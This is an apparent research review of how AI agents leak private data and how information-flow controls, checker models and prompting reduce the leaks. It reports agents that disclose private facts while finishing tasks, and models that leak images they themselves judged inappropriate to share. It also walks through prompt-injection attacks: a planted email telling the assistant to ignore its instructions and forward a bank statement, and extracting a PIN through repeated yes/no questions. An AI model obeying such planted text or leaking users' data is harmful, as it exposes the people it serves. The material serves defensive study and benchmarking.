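Suppose the impostor asks the assistant whether the client's four-digit PIN is above 4999. Either answer leaves 5,000 candidates and so reveals exactly one bit. Each further question can roughly halve the remaining candidates. Thirteen answers can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 of the 10,000 possible PINs, but fourteen can distinguish up to 16,384, so the impostor can learn the whole PIN from fourteen answers that each reveal at most one bit.

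How much an answer reveals depends on the question. "Is it 4821?" also has a yes/no answer, but the answer is almost always no, which rules out only one of 10,000 candidates. On average, it reveals about 0.0015 bits. This is why a bank can let a cash machine check PINs, provided it limits the number of tries. A cruder measure, which Sabelfeld and Sands attribute to Lowe, roughly counts the distinguishable outcomes and assumes the worst case. It gives one bit for both questions.

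A budget has to cover all conversations together, or the impostor can spread the questions across them. Garby and colleagues describe a case in existing software for protecting agents, where an outsider could learn one bit per run, namely whether the software had blocked the attempt. An ordinary retry loop around the software let an attacker repeat this until they had the entire secret. Even a total budget of ten bits can be too large for a four-digit PIN. Ten well-chosen yes/no answers leave nine or ten possible PINs, so a thief with three tries at a cash machine has about a 30% chance of guessing the right one, compared with 0.03% at the start.

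As in a CMDP, an average can hide a rare disaster. An assistant that reveals the whole PIN in one conversation per thousand leaks an average of only 0.013 bits per conversation. Bits also don't measure harm. If one client in ten has a tax notice, revealing whether a particular client has one leaks less than half a bit on average. The tax return that the real accountant needs contains thousands of bits, many of which the accountant already knows.

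### Who sends what to whom, and on what terms

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, addresses a question that none of these definitions answers: why the accountant should have the return at all. It holds that a disclosure is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Nissenbaum (2007) presents it as a framework for judging flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which governs how and why the information may pass. The flow is proper when the accountant gets the return to file the client's taxes, but passing the same return on to a mortgage broker probably breaks a norm.

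Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, who include Nissenbaum, put part of the theory into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before or after something else. Within a setting such as tax advice, their condition has this form:

$$\square\,\forall p_1,p_2,q,m,t:\ \mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m)\wedge \mathrm{contains}(m,q,t)\ \rightarrow\ \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big).$$

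The square means "at every moment". Whenever *p*₁ sends *p*₂ a message *m* that contains information of type *t* about *q*, at least one positive norm φ⁺ must permit it and every negative norm φ⁻ must be satisfied. A flow that no positive norm mentions is therefore forbidden. For the tax papers, a positive norm could be

$$\begin{aligned}\varphi^{+}=\;&\mathrm{inrole}(p_1,\text{assistant})\wedge \mathrm{inrole}(q,\text{client})\wedge \mathrm{accountant\_of}(p_2,q)\\ &\wedge\ t\in\{\text{tax return},\text{account number}\}\ \wedge\ \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{asked\_for\_tax\_help}(q,p_1),\end{aligned}$$

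where the filled diamond means "at some earlier moment". A negative norm could add that account numbers also need the client's confirmation:

$$\varphi^{-}=\big(t=\text{account number}\big)\rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{confirmed}(q,p_1,p_2).$$

Together these let the assistant send the real accountant the return immediately and the account numbers once the client agrees. The assistant may not send the doctor's letters, because no positive norm covers them.

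The same logic can express clauses of real laws. The slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* analyse a clause of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial data, that requires a financial institution to notify a consumer before or after it shares their non-public information with an unaffiliated company. The clause supplies all five elements of a flow, with the notice as the transmission principle. But because the notice can come afterwards, the clause is hard to enforce without a deadline, as is the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer.

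#### A recipient who lies

The impostor is not the client's accountant, so accountant_of(*p*₂, *q*) is false and the norm correctly forbids sending the return. But the assistant cannot determine this without knowing who is writing. To make the norm checkable, its author has to replace this condition with one about evidence, such as "the client has confirmed this address" or "the message carries the accountant's digital signature".

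The specification then includes the choice of evidence and any errors that come with it. Accepting a known address as proof has the same weakness as the contact-list rule, because an impostor with access to the accountant's mailbox can satisfy both. Requiring the client to telephone the accountant first would probably stop that impostor, but a client who is on a plane on Friday would miss the filing. Whoever writes the specification could require stronger proof where a mistake would do more harm, such as a telephone call before the agent sends the account numbers, but only a known address before it gives the date of the next meeting.

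#### Norms that people dispute

Suppose the client's husband asks for the tax return, which lists both spouses' income. Some couples would find this request ordinary and others would not. The logic can state either norm but offers no way to choose between them. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) translate users' expectations into rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, so that a program can check whether a flow of information is appropriate. They also describe a fundamental mismatch between privacy rules that programs can apply and users' "ever shifting" expectations.

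People who build tests for agents often avoid the problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) write contextual integrity as a machine-readable contract that lists the people in a scenario, the protected facts and who must not receive each one. To decide which facts to protect, they ask a language model to judge each disclosure three times in each of three roles, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They protect a fact only if the model finds the disclosure inappropriate in all three roles. This makes the verdicts more dependable, but it excludes cases like the husband's, so a good score would not show how an agent handles them.

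Staab and colleagues simplify differently, by giving each sensitive fact in their test an allow-set, the list of people who may know it. A program can check a name against the list, but the list does not record the purpose for which the fact may be shared. If the accountant is on the list for the tax return, the assistant may send the accountant the return at any time and for any reason.

### Harmless facts that combine

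Every norm above refers to a type of information, but some data have no evident type. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of bare GPS coordinates, which seem to mean nothing and so escape the norms, but acquire a meaning once someone matches them with a map. Goguen and Meseguer had already excluded from their approach the related aggregation problem, in which someone infers forbidden information from pieces that are each permitted.

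*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) studies this problem in agents that remember earlier conversations. It describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, later mentions its booking code, and later still comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is in counselling, but an agent that remembers all three can work it out and might mention it in a packing list for the trip.

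Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. Three language models checked each case by reading the conversations. All three had to agree that no single conversation revealed the secret, and at least two had to find it in the full history. An agent then received an ordinary task that did not require the secret, with an instruction not to volunteer private facts. Yang and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the secret as disclosed if at least two of the three answers stated the person, the service, the place and the date.

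When Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, wrote the answers, the agent disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases with the full history and in none without any history. When each of six memory systems selected what the agent saw, the rate ranged from 5.9% to 13.9%. With every memory system, however, the agent disclosed the secret in at least one case where it had not done so with the full history.

Yang and colleagues replaced the names and reference codes that tied different records to the same person, and looked at 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, so the danger came largely from the links between records. A definition of a leak that only checked whether those three facts were present would have treated the records the same before and after the change.

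The cases are synthetic, language models graded the answers, and the agent completed only about 14% to 20% of its tasks with the memory systems, so the percentages may not carry over to a capable assistant with a real mailbox. Still, all seven models tested leaked secrets. A filter that checked each finished answer almost eliminated disclosure, but someone had already written the norm for it by specifying what the task permitted.

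In MemJoin, the agent itself combines the facts. The recipient can also combine them, and Staab and colleagues count this among the main ways agents leak. An impostor might ask the assistant for the client's birthday, supposedly to send a card, and a week later for a former address, supposedly to trace a parcel. A norm could reasonably permit each reply, yet the two together may answer a bank's security questions. To forbid the second reply, the norm would have to refer to what the caller already knows, and the assistant can observe only the part of that knowledge it supplied itself.

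### Where each definition fails

The table applies one version of each definition to the running example. Noninterference and explicit secrecy cover everyone except the client. The declassification rule is noninterference, except that the return may go to the accountant's known address and callers may be told a birthday or a former address. The contextual norm permits the same flows and accepts the known address as proof of identity. The bit budget is one bit per conversation.

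| Case | Right verdict | Definitions that give the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The real accountant receives the return | allow | noninterference, explicit secrecy, bit budget |
| An impostor at an unknown address receives the return | forbid | none |
| Assistant B's choice of reply gives away the tax notice | forbid | explicit secrecy, bit budget, and the contextual norm if the reply does not count as containing tax information |
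| An impostor gets the PIN from one yes/no answer in each of 14 conversations | forbid | explicit secrecy, bit budget |
| An impostor using the accountant's own mailbox receives the return | forbid | declassification rule, contextual norm |
| One caller collects the birthday and the former address | forbid | declassification rule, contextual norm |

The declassification rule fails only in the last two cases, because it still requires noninterference for everything outside the stated exceptions. A contextual norm can supply those exceptions, since it specifies who needs which papers and why. Handling the last two cases requires better proof of identity and a record of what each caller has already learned.

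## Can the software around the model guarantee that data does not leak?

A rule about who may receive the tax return works only if something checks each of the assistant's actions against it. If the model does the checking, an impostor who fools the model also gets past the rule. In information-flow control, ordinary software does the checking. It labels data by sensitivity and trustworthiness and blocks flows that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind that Microsoft researchers built for language-model agents.

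### Two labels on every piece of data

In FIDES, each piece of data carries a confidentiality label and an integrity label. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. For an e-mail, Costa and colleagues list the sender and the recipients. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have written the data, and "trusted" otherwise. A statement from the client's bank might be labeled (trusted, {client, bank}), and a message from a stranger might be labeled (untrusted, {client, stranger}).

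Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data must respect the restrictions on all of them. The software works out the new label with an operation called a join:

$$(i_1,R_1)\sqcup(i_2,R_2)=(i_1\sqcup i_2,\;R_1\cap R_2).$$

The result is trusted only if both parts are, and only people on both lists may read it. A summary of the bank statement and the stranger's message therefore gets the label (untrusted, {client}). The labels form a lattice, which here means that any two labels have a single least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both.

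Any word a model reads might influence any word it writes. FIDES therefore gives each model output the join of the labels on all the text in the model's context. It initially labels the client's own messages as trusted and public.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a security rule for that tool. An integrity rule allows the call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. A confidentiality rule allows data to go out only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. In the researchers' tests, the software allowed an e-mail to be sent if the call satisfied either rule. The model takes no part in the comparison, so nobody can change the outcome by arguing with the model.

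### A malicious e-mail, step by step

Suppose the client asks the assistant to summarise this week's e-mails and send the summary to the accountant. The mailbox has the bank statement at the top and an e-mail from the impostor further down. In that e-mail, modelled on an example by Costa and colleagues, the impostor tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the top message to the impostor's address.

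In the simplest kind of agent, the text of every message enters the context, and the context's label becomes (untrusted, {client}). If the model obeys the impostor, it proposes a call that sends the statement to the impostor's address. The impostor is not a permitted reader, so the call fails the confidentiality rule. The model made the decision in an untrusted context, so the call also fails the integrity rule, and the software refuses it. Unfortunately, the call that sends the summary to the accountant fails both rules for the same reasons.

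FIDES avoids this problem by keeping restricted text away from the main model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

1. The main model calls the mail tool and receives names such as `#email_2.body` instead of the messages.
2. It asks a second, quarantined model to summarise those variables. The quarantined model reads the impostor's instruction but has no tools with which to carry it out.
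3. The software stores the summary in a new variable, labelled (untrusted, {client}).
4. The main model calls the mail tool with the accountant's address and the name of that variable. Its own context is still trusted, so the call satisfies the integrity rule and the summary goes out.

The accountant was not a permitted reader of the bank statement, but the client asked for the release and no untrusted text influenced the decision. This puts the rule about who controls a release into practice. The impostor can still influence what the summary contains. Costa and colleagues mention an e-mail that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. An e-mail could also ask the model to include account numbers, although these would reach the accountant and not the impostor.

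Sometimes the main model's next step depends on the content of a message, as when the client wants a calendar entry whenever the accountant has asked for a meeting. The main model can query the quarantined model and fix a schema for the answer, such as true or false, which the software enforces as the quarantined model writes. The label records the answer's type. A security rule may let an untrusted true-or-false answer influence an action, because the answer carries at most one bit and has no room for an instruction. The impostor may still cause a wrong answer. The label also doesn't record the number of answers, since joining two true-or-false labels gives the same type again. A rule that released confidential true-or-false answers could therefore leak a four-digit PIN in fourteen answers.

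### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that such checks can enforce safety properties and explicit secrecy, a definition under which only copying counts as a leak. Their labelling treats everything the model writes as a copy of everything it has read, so the confidentiality rule would catch Assistant B, which revealed the tax notice through its choice of reply.

Information can still escape through the choice of action. Suppose the assistant has fetched two public leaflets from the web and stored them in variables. It sends a caller one leaflet if the client has a tax notice and the other if not. Each leaflet keeps its public label, so either call passes the check, and the caller learns whether the client has a notice. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because enforcing noninterference would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret. The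 permissive rule for e-mail deliberately opens another gap by treating any release the model chooses in a trusted context as intended.

The guarantee assumes that the labels are right and that the user's messages, the model, its standing instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. It also assumes that an attacker can plant text in the data that tools read and can watch the effects of tool calls, but cannot see the exchanges with the model. The analysis does not cover leaks through timing or message length.

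The guarantee also depends on the exact rule. In the tests, the integrity rule covered the decision to call a tool but not the arguments. Suppose the client writes "send my return to the address in the accountant's latest e-mail", and that e-mail is really from the impostor. The main model can pass the address along as a variable without reading it, so its context stays trusted and the return goes to the impostor. FIDES can also require the recipient's address itself to be trusted. That would block this e-mail, but also any e-mail to a new address that the real accountant had sent.

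### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. Attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack in the same setting, using attack texts that name the agent's tools. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that has no variables or quarantined model. The completion rates below are averages over the four settings in runs without attacks.

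| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The checks account for the security, since the basic agent with the same checks also stopped every attack. The variables and the quarantined model recover 8 percentage points of the lost usefulness with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. In the same comparison, 20 attacks succeeded against the best earlier defence, in which the model discards tools it does not need before it starts.

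The software causes many of the remaining failures by design. A banking task may require the agent to read a bill and pay it, but reading the bill makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment. Other failures come from the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names, and with checks on, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks using GPT-4o but 68% using o1.

AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers reached zero by removing cases in which the software had blocked the call, the security rules permitted the action, or the attack only changed the wording of an answer. They had also labelled a field as untrusted whenever some attack in the benchmark used it, so the test measures how FIDES performs when the labels match the places an attacker can reach. They left out the fixed answer schemas, which most of the tasks did not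 need.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left AgentDojo out of their tests because frontier models now resist its planted instructions without any defence. By 2026, FIDES's mechanisms were part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and Kravchenko and colleagues compared two configurations of them with their own system. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, attacks on these configurations succeeded in 5% to 31% of runs when the prompt encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions.

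The developers of a rival system wrote the security rules, so this is weak evidence about how well FIDES can do. It does show that a missing rule can let many attacks through. One configuration had no check on data passing from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks through the memory succeeded.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

FIDES lets the model choose its next step after seeing some results. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) requires the model to write the whole plan before any tool runs, and the model never sees what the tools return. The software then tracks the labels through the plan, including its conditions. If a plan says "if there is a tax notice, send leaflet A, otherwise send leaflet B", both sending steps get the notice's confidentiality label. The software would therefore block the leak that FIDES misses.

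SPA also checks every argument of a tool call. If an attacker wrote the account number on an invoice, a plan to pay it can match the user's request and still send the money to the attacker. The payment tool requires trusted input, so the software rejects the plan. Labels stay with stored data, so an invoice that the agent saved on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday.

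Girrens and Wang tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. None of 949 attack runs succeeded with the label checks on, but only four succeeded with them off, because planted instructions could not reach the planning model in either case. When there was no attack, the checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended with a rejected plan, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. The model cannot retry after a rejection, because repeated rejections could teach it to write an unsafe plan that passes the checks.

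On this benchmark, the checks prevented four attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. That comparison probably understates their benefit, because the benchmark's attacks use planted instructions rather than false account numbers. But it also shows how much ordinary work involves acting on untrusted input from outsiders, such as the real accountant's e-mail about Friday's deadline.

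### Labels that only tighten

Joining labels can add restrictions but never remove them. Suppose the assistant's context contains the bank statement, which the client and the bank may read, and a message from the accountant, which the client and the accountant may read. Only the client may then receive anything derived from that context. This build-up of restrictions is called label creep, and it gets worse when several agents pass labelled data to each other.

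In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far a better arrangement of agents can limit label creep. They simulated how labels move, without running a language model. Most of the experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 20 tool calls divided at random among five agents. Some calls needed the results of others, and some introduced a "sensitive" label. Any agent that received or relayed sensitive data kept the label permanently.

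The researchers measured the loss of usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict system might block those. They compared each arrangement *G* with an ideal one, *G*_min, which links two agents directly whenever one needs the other's results and has no other links:

$$L_{\text{excess}}(\tau,G)=L(\tau,G)-L(\tau,G_{\min}),$$

where τ here stands for the task. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which every message passes through a coordinator. It was about 4 points for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other, did as well as the ideal. A coordinator who relays one bank statement carries its label into everything that follows, while a direct link spares the agents in between.

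Across nine arrangements, the loss tended to be lower when a larger share of the possible links existed (rank correlation −0.96). Nine is a small sample, though the pattern has a simple explanation. Denser networks need fewer relays, but they have more links to monitor, with 10 in a mesh of five agents and 190 in a mesh of twenty. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the loss.

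Even the ideal arrangement lost usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot solve the problem. They counted calls under a sensitive label, not failed tasks, so their figures do not show how much work a real system would lose.

### A separate checker

If labels can only become stricter, something else has to decide when to release data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives this decision to a second language model, the checker. The paper's adversary resembles the impostor, who talks to the agent and plants no hidden instructions. Software intercepts every outgoing message or edit. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, the software shows the checker those records and the proposed text, and the checker answers "safe" or "blocked". The checker never sees the conversation, so the impostor's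 story can reach it only through the proposed text.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe", so the guarantee depends on the checker's accuracy. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2 in 105 scenarios, running each three times. Attacks that disguised a disclosure as ordinary work on a shared document extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items from an agent prompted to verify identity and consent. With the interceptor and checker, those attacks extracted 0.5%, and no attack extracted more than 3.3%. The most common error was missing a paraphrase.

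The protected agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. This result depends heavily on the checker's judgement. When the researchers replaced that judgement with an automatic "blocked" verdict, the agent completed no tasks, and with an automatic "safe" verdict it leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items.

However, none of the harmless tasks called for private data. In a separate test, where the data's owner was willing to consent and disclosure was the right outcome, the protected agent passed on only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% under the prompt-based defences. This was mainly because it asked for consent less often. At that rate, the real accountant would fail to get the tax return about two times in three.

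### Finding another way

When a call is blocked, APPA, the system Kravchenko and colleagues developed, searches for a permitted way to do the same thing. It may tell the agent to complete a missing step first, run an approved tool that removes the sensitive details, or get permission for this one call. If the assistant tries to send the tax return, the client could approve a single e-mail with exactly that recipient and attachment, but the approval would not cover a second e-mail.

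The agent can also read risky material in a temporary branch. A copy of the agent reads the accountant's message and returns only the fields the main agent specified in advance, such as a date and the type of document requested. The software then discards the rest of the branch, so the text of the message never enters the main context. As with the fixed schemas in FIDES, a malicious message could still produce a false date, so whoever deploys the system has to decide whether to trust such fields.

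Before a call runs, APPA also predicts what label it would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it in one step. Checking the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on AgentThreatBench and on 20 longer office scenarios, and observed no successful attack in 1,320 runs. The agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% in the office scenarios. One model's completion rate in the office scenarios fell to 35.0% when APPA no longer suggested remedies, and to 56.5% when it no longer used temporary branches. The remedies therefore account for much of APPA's usefulness, though neither change let an attack through. But the 1,320 runs repeat the same 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence of security than runs on 1,320 different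 tasks would be.

### Measuring influence

An output would also pick up fewer labels if it inherited them only from the text that influenced it. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates this influence. A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and the method calculates how far small random changes to one passage's numbers would shift the probabilities of the model's next word. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction and 27 bits to the employer's criteria.

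The underlying theorem, which the researchers checked with the proof checker Lean, gives an upper bound:

$$I(U;Y)\;\le\;\tfrac12\log\det\big(\mathbf 1+\tau M\big)+o(\tau)\qquad\text{as }\tau\to 0.$$

The left side is the information that the next word *Y* reveals about the random change *U*. On the right, τ is now the variance of the change, **1** is the identity matrix, and the matrix *M* describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the output. The error term *o*(τ) shrinks faster than τ.

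The bound holds only for very small changes to the existing text. Testing for a leak of the tax notice means comparing replies with and without it. Removing a whole notice is not a small change, so the theorem does not cover that case. A passage with a low score may still be unsafe to ignore, because one bit is enough to reveal whether the notice exists.

The method is better at detecting planted instructions than leaks. Štorek and colleagues measured how often it ranked a run that broke the rules above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.91 on AgentDojo and 0.92 on another benchmark of planted instructions, but only 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks.

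In a comparison on finding the text responsible, the method was more accurate on average than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and cost about $16, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5. It normally needs access to the inner workings of the agent's model, but it can use a much smaller model instead. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model replaced a 120-billion-parameter one, no measure of detection changed by more than 0.9 percentage points.

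A second model still has to judge whether the influence was harmful, because a good summary should be influenced by the e-mails it summarises. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was given only the three most influential passages for each action. On the two benchmarks of planted instructions, it matched GPT-5.5, which was given the full trajectories, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

### Wrong labels and a persuaded client

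All these systems depend on correct data labels. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the addresses on an e-mail are only a guess at who may read it, because people may have shared it more widely. That error makes the software too strict, but other errors make it too lax, as when the impostor has taken over the accountant's mailbox. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted once a detector has found no planted instructions in it. The system would then trust any instruction the detector missed, and they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

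The impostor can also deceive the client instead of the assistant. Suppose the impostor phones the client, claims to be from the accountant's office and says that the e-mail address has changed. The client then tells the assistant to send the return to the new address. FIDES treats the instruction as trusted, finds no untrusted text in the context and allows the e-mail. SPA also treats the user's request as trusted. In APPA, the client's approval can authorise this specific call, and Shim and colleagues' system accepts a new recipient once the owner of the data agrees.

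Confirmation prompts offer limited help because people tire of them and, as Costa and colleagues point out, attackers can persuade users to agree. FIDES could instead require an e-mail to satisfy both the integrity and confidentiality rules. This would stop the return from reaching the impostor, who is not on its list of readers, but it would also stop the client from sending it to a newly hired accountant.

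## How well do models judge what to disclose, and can they be trained to do it better?

Software can enforce a rule about who may receive a user's tax return, but it can't determine which details belong in an e-mail to the accountant about Friday's filing. The model writing the e-mail usually has to judge that. Several groups tested this judgement in 2026, both in settings where everyone is honest and against an impostor who lies over many turns.

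### Leaks when nobody attacks

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested fifteen computer-use agents, which operate ordinary applications on a person's behalf. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios. In each one, the agent works in a simulated workspace containing messages, calendar entries and lists, and receives an everyday request, such as sending a colleague the office supplies list. The agent's message must include some items and leave out others, such as the personal shopping next to the supplies. A scenario counts as completed if the message includes every required item and as a leak if it includes any forbidden item, so a scenario can count as both. A text-matching program and a language model scored the messages, and two human annotators largely agreed with the scores.

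Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. On average, agents completed 68.8% of scenarios and leaked in 67.9%.

| Agent | Completed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked, when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
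| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The last column counts only the scenarios an agent attempted. GPT-5.4's leak rate was low in large part because it refused two requests in five, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did the work and usually left out the information it should have withheld. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most scenarios and also leaked information in the most.

These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use. A search program generated the scenarios and kept those in which other models finished the task and leaked, so Goel and Gurevych treat the results as a ranking. The agents' task was also easier than in real use, because they received the workspace as text and only had to write the message. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to operate the applications itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one of those 6 runs, the user asked it to tell Nora what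 remained on a to-do list, and it sent her all twelve items, including those about the vet, the plumber and an outside business contact.

Leak rates also vary widely among newer models. Guo and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks, again selected because another agent had leaked in them. Every combination completed at least 93.8% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of the tasks when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, an alternative. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. A single run understates the risk, since Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of the tasks when each was run five times.

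The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they should have withheld and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Models seem better at recognising data that is sensitive almost everywhere, such as a card number, than data that is inappropriate to share only in some contexts, such as a client's holiday plans in a message to an accountant.

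### Knowing the norm and breaking it

Models may not know which disclosures are improper. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,026 pairs of cases. Each pair uses one photograph that is appropriate to share in one case and inappropriate in the other. For example, it might be appropriate to send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer screening that person for a job. The model reads a record of an agent's work up to the point of sending. In one test it answers whether sharing the image would be appropriate, and in the other it takes the next action itself.

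Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and its scores imply that it approved roughly 15% of the inappropriate disclosures. When it acted, it leaked the image in 91.6% of those cases. GPT-5 approved a similar share, about 16%, but leaked the image less often, in 56.9% of cases. These models are now old, and GPT-4o both helped write the cases and graded the actions. Still, grading errors can hardly explain such a large gap between what the models approved and what they leaked, since in 59% of the image leaks the model attached the file itself.

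Wang and Zhang conclude that models do not reliably check their actions against their own judgement. The test supports this because the model has the same record when it acts as when someone questions it, and it answers the question correctly.

Pressure to finish the task probably contributes to leaks. In every MPCI-Bench story, the image is useful for the task. In tests by Staab and colleagues, between 85.6% and 92.3% of leaks came in steps where the agent achieved what the user wanted, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not notice them. Goel and Gurevych point instead to the amount of material an agent has to sort through. They removed the screenshots from some agents' input, leaving only a text description of the screen, and detected no change in leakage. Page layout is therefore an unlikely cause, although each comparison used only 12 to 22 runs.

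### Longer conversations and more reasoning

A conversation gives an agent several chances to say too much. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents talk to each other, each with a memory containing an average of about 147 facts on an invented person. The sender opens the conversation with a purpose, such as negotiating with a landlord, and the receiver plays the landlord. GPT-5 labelled which of the sender's facts were appropriate to share for each purpose. The leakage rate is the proportion of inappropriate facts that the sender states in full, so a rate of 4% means the sender discloses four out of 100 inappropriate facts in one conversation.

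Increasing the number of turns from one to six roughly tripled the leak rate for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from about 1.6% to 4.9%. The rate rose by 40% from a low base for Llama 3.1 8B and didn't change for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. The evidence for the general claim that leakage grows with the number of turns therefore comes mainly from one small model. Most leaks came early, and the rate per turn was usually highest in the first or second turn.

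Leakage depended far more on the sender's model than on the receiver's. Average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% across the five receiver models, but the receivers were cooperative and had no reason to seek privileged information.

Qwen3 models leaked slightly more when they reasoned at length before answering. The rate was 2.2% with reasoning and 1.8% without it for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 4.0% and 3.6% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that written reasoning brings up more private facts, which can then end up in the reply. But the larger model may simply have shared more of everything, since with reasoning on it also shared 33.0% of the facts the task required, up from 27.8%. Across all seven senders, those that shared more of the required facts generally leaked more too. All seven were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and a stronger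 model can combine high task completion with fairly low leakage, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on AgentCIBench.

### Making the model ask first

If a model judges well when someone asks, its instructions can make it ask itself. Goel and Gurevych tried three such instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro:

- read only the fields the task needs, and ignore neighbouring entries;
- check each item against four criteria, including whether the task needs it and whether it suits the recipient;
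- before writing, list the recipient and the norms that apply to that person.

With the last of these, leakage in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The other two had similar effects. A privacy instruction can raise completion because working out what Nora needs to know also helps the agent include it.

Filtering messages after they were written worked less well. A separate model that removed sensitive details from finished messages cut the overall leak rate from 37.7% to 10.2%, but task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it also deleted details the recipient needed.

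Wang and Zhang found a similar benefit from having the model check its action against privacy norms before taking it. Image leaks fell from 82.1% to 29.6% for Mistral Large 3 and from 80.0% to 13.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while both models still shared at least 90% of the images they should have. Telling the models to reason step by step before sharing worked less reliably. It cut Mistral's leaks to 8.6%, but Mistral then shared only 13.4% of the appropriate images, and Qwen still leaked 69.1% of the inappropriate ones.

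A general instruction to protect privacy may not help. When Staab and colleagues told models to preserve the user's privacy, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share fell from 89.5% to 86.3%. The successful prompts may have worked better because they gave the model a specific question to answer, such as who will read this. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

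### Planning around the recipient

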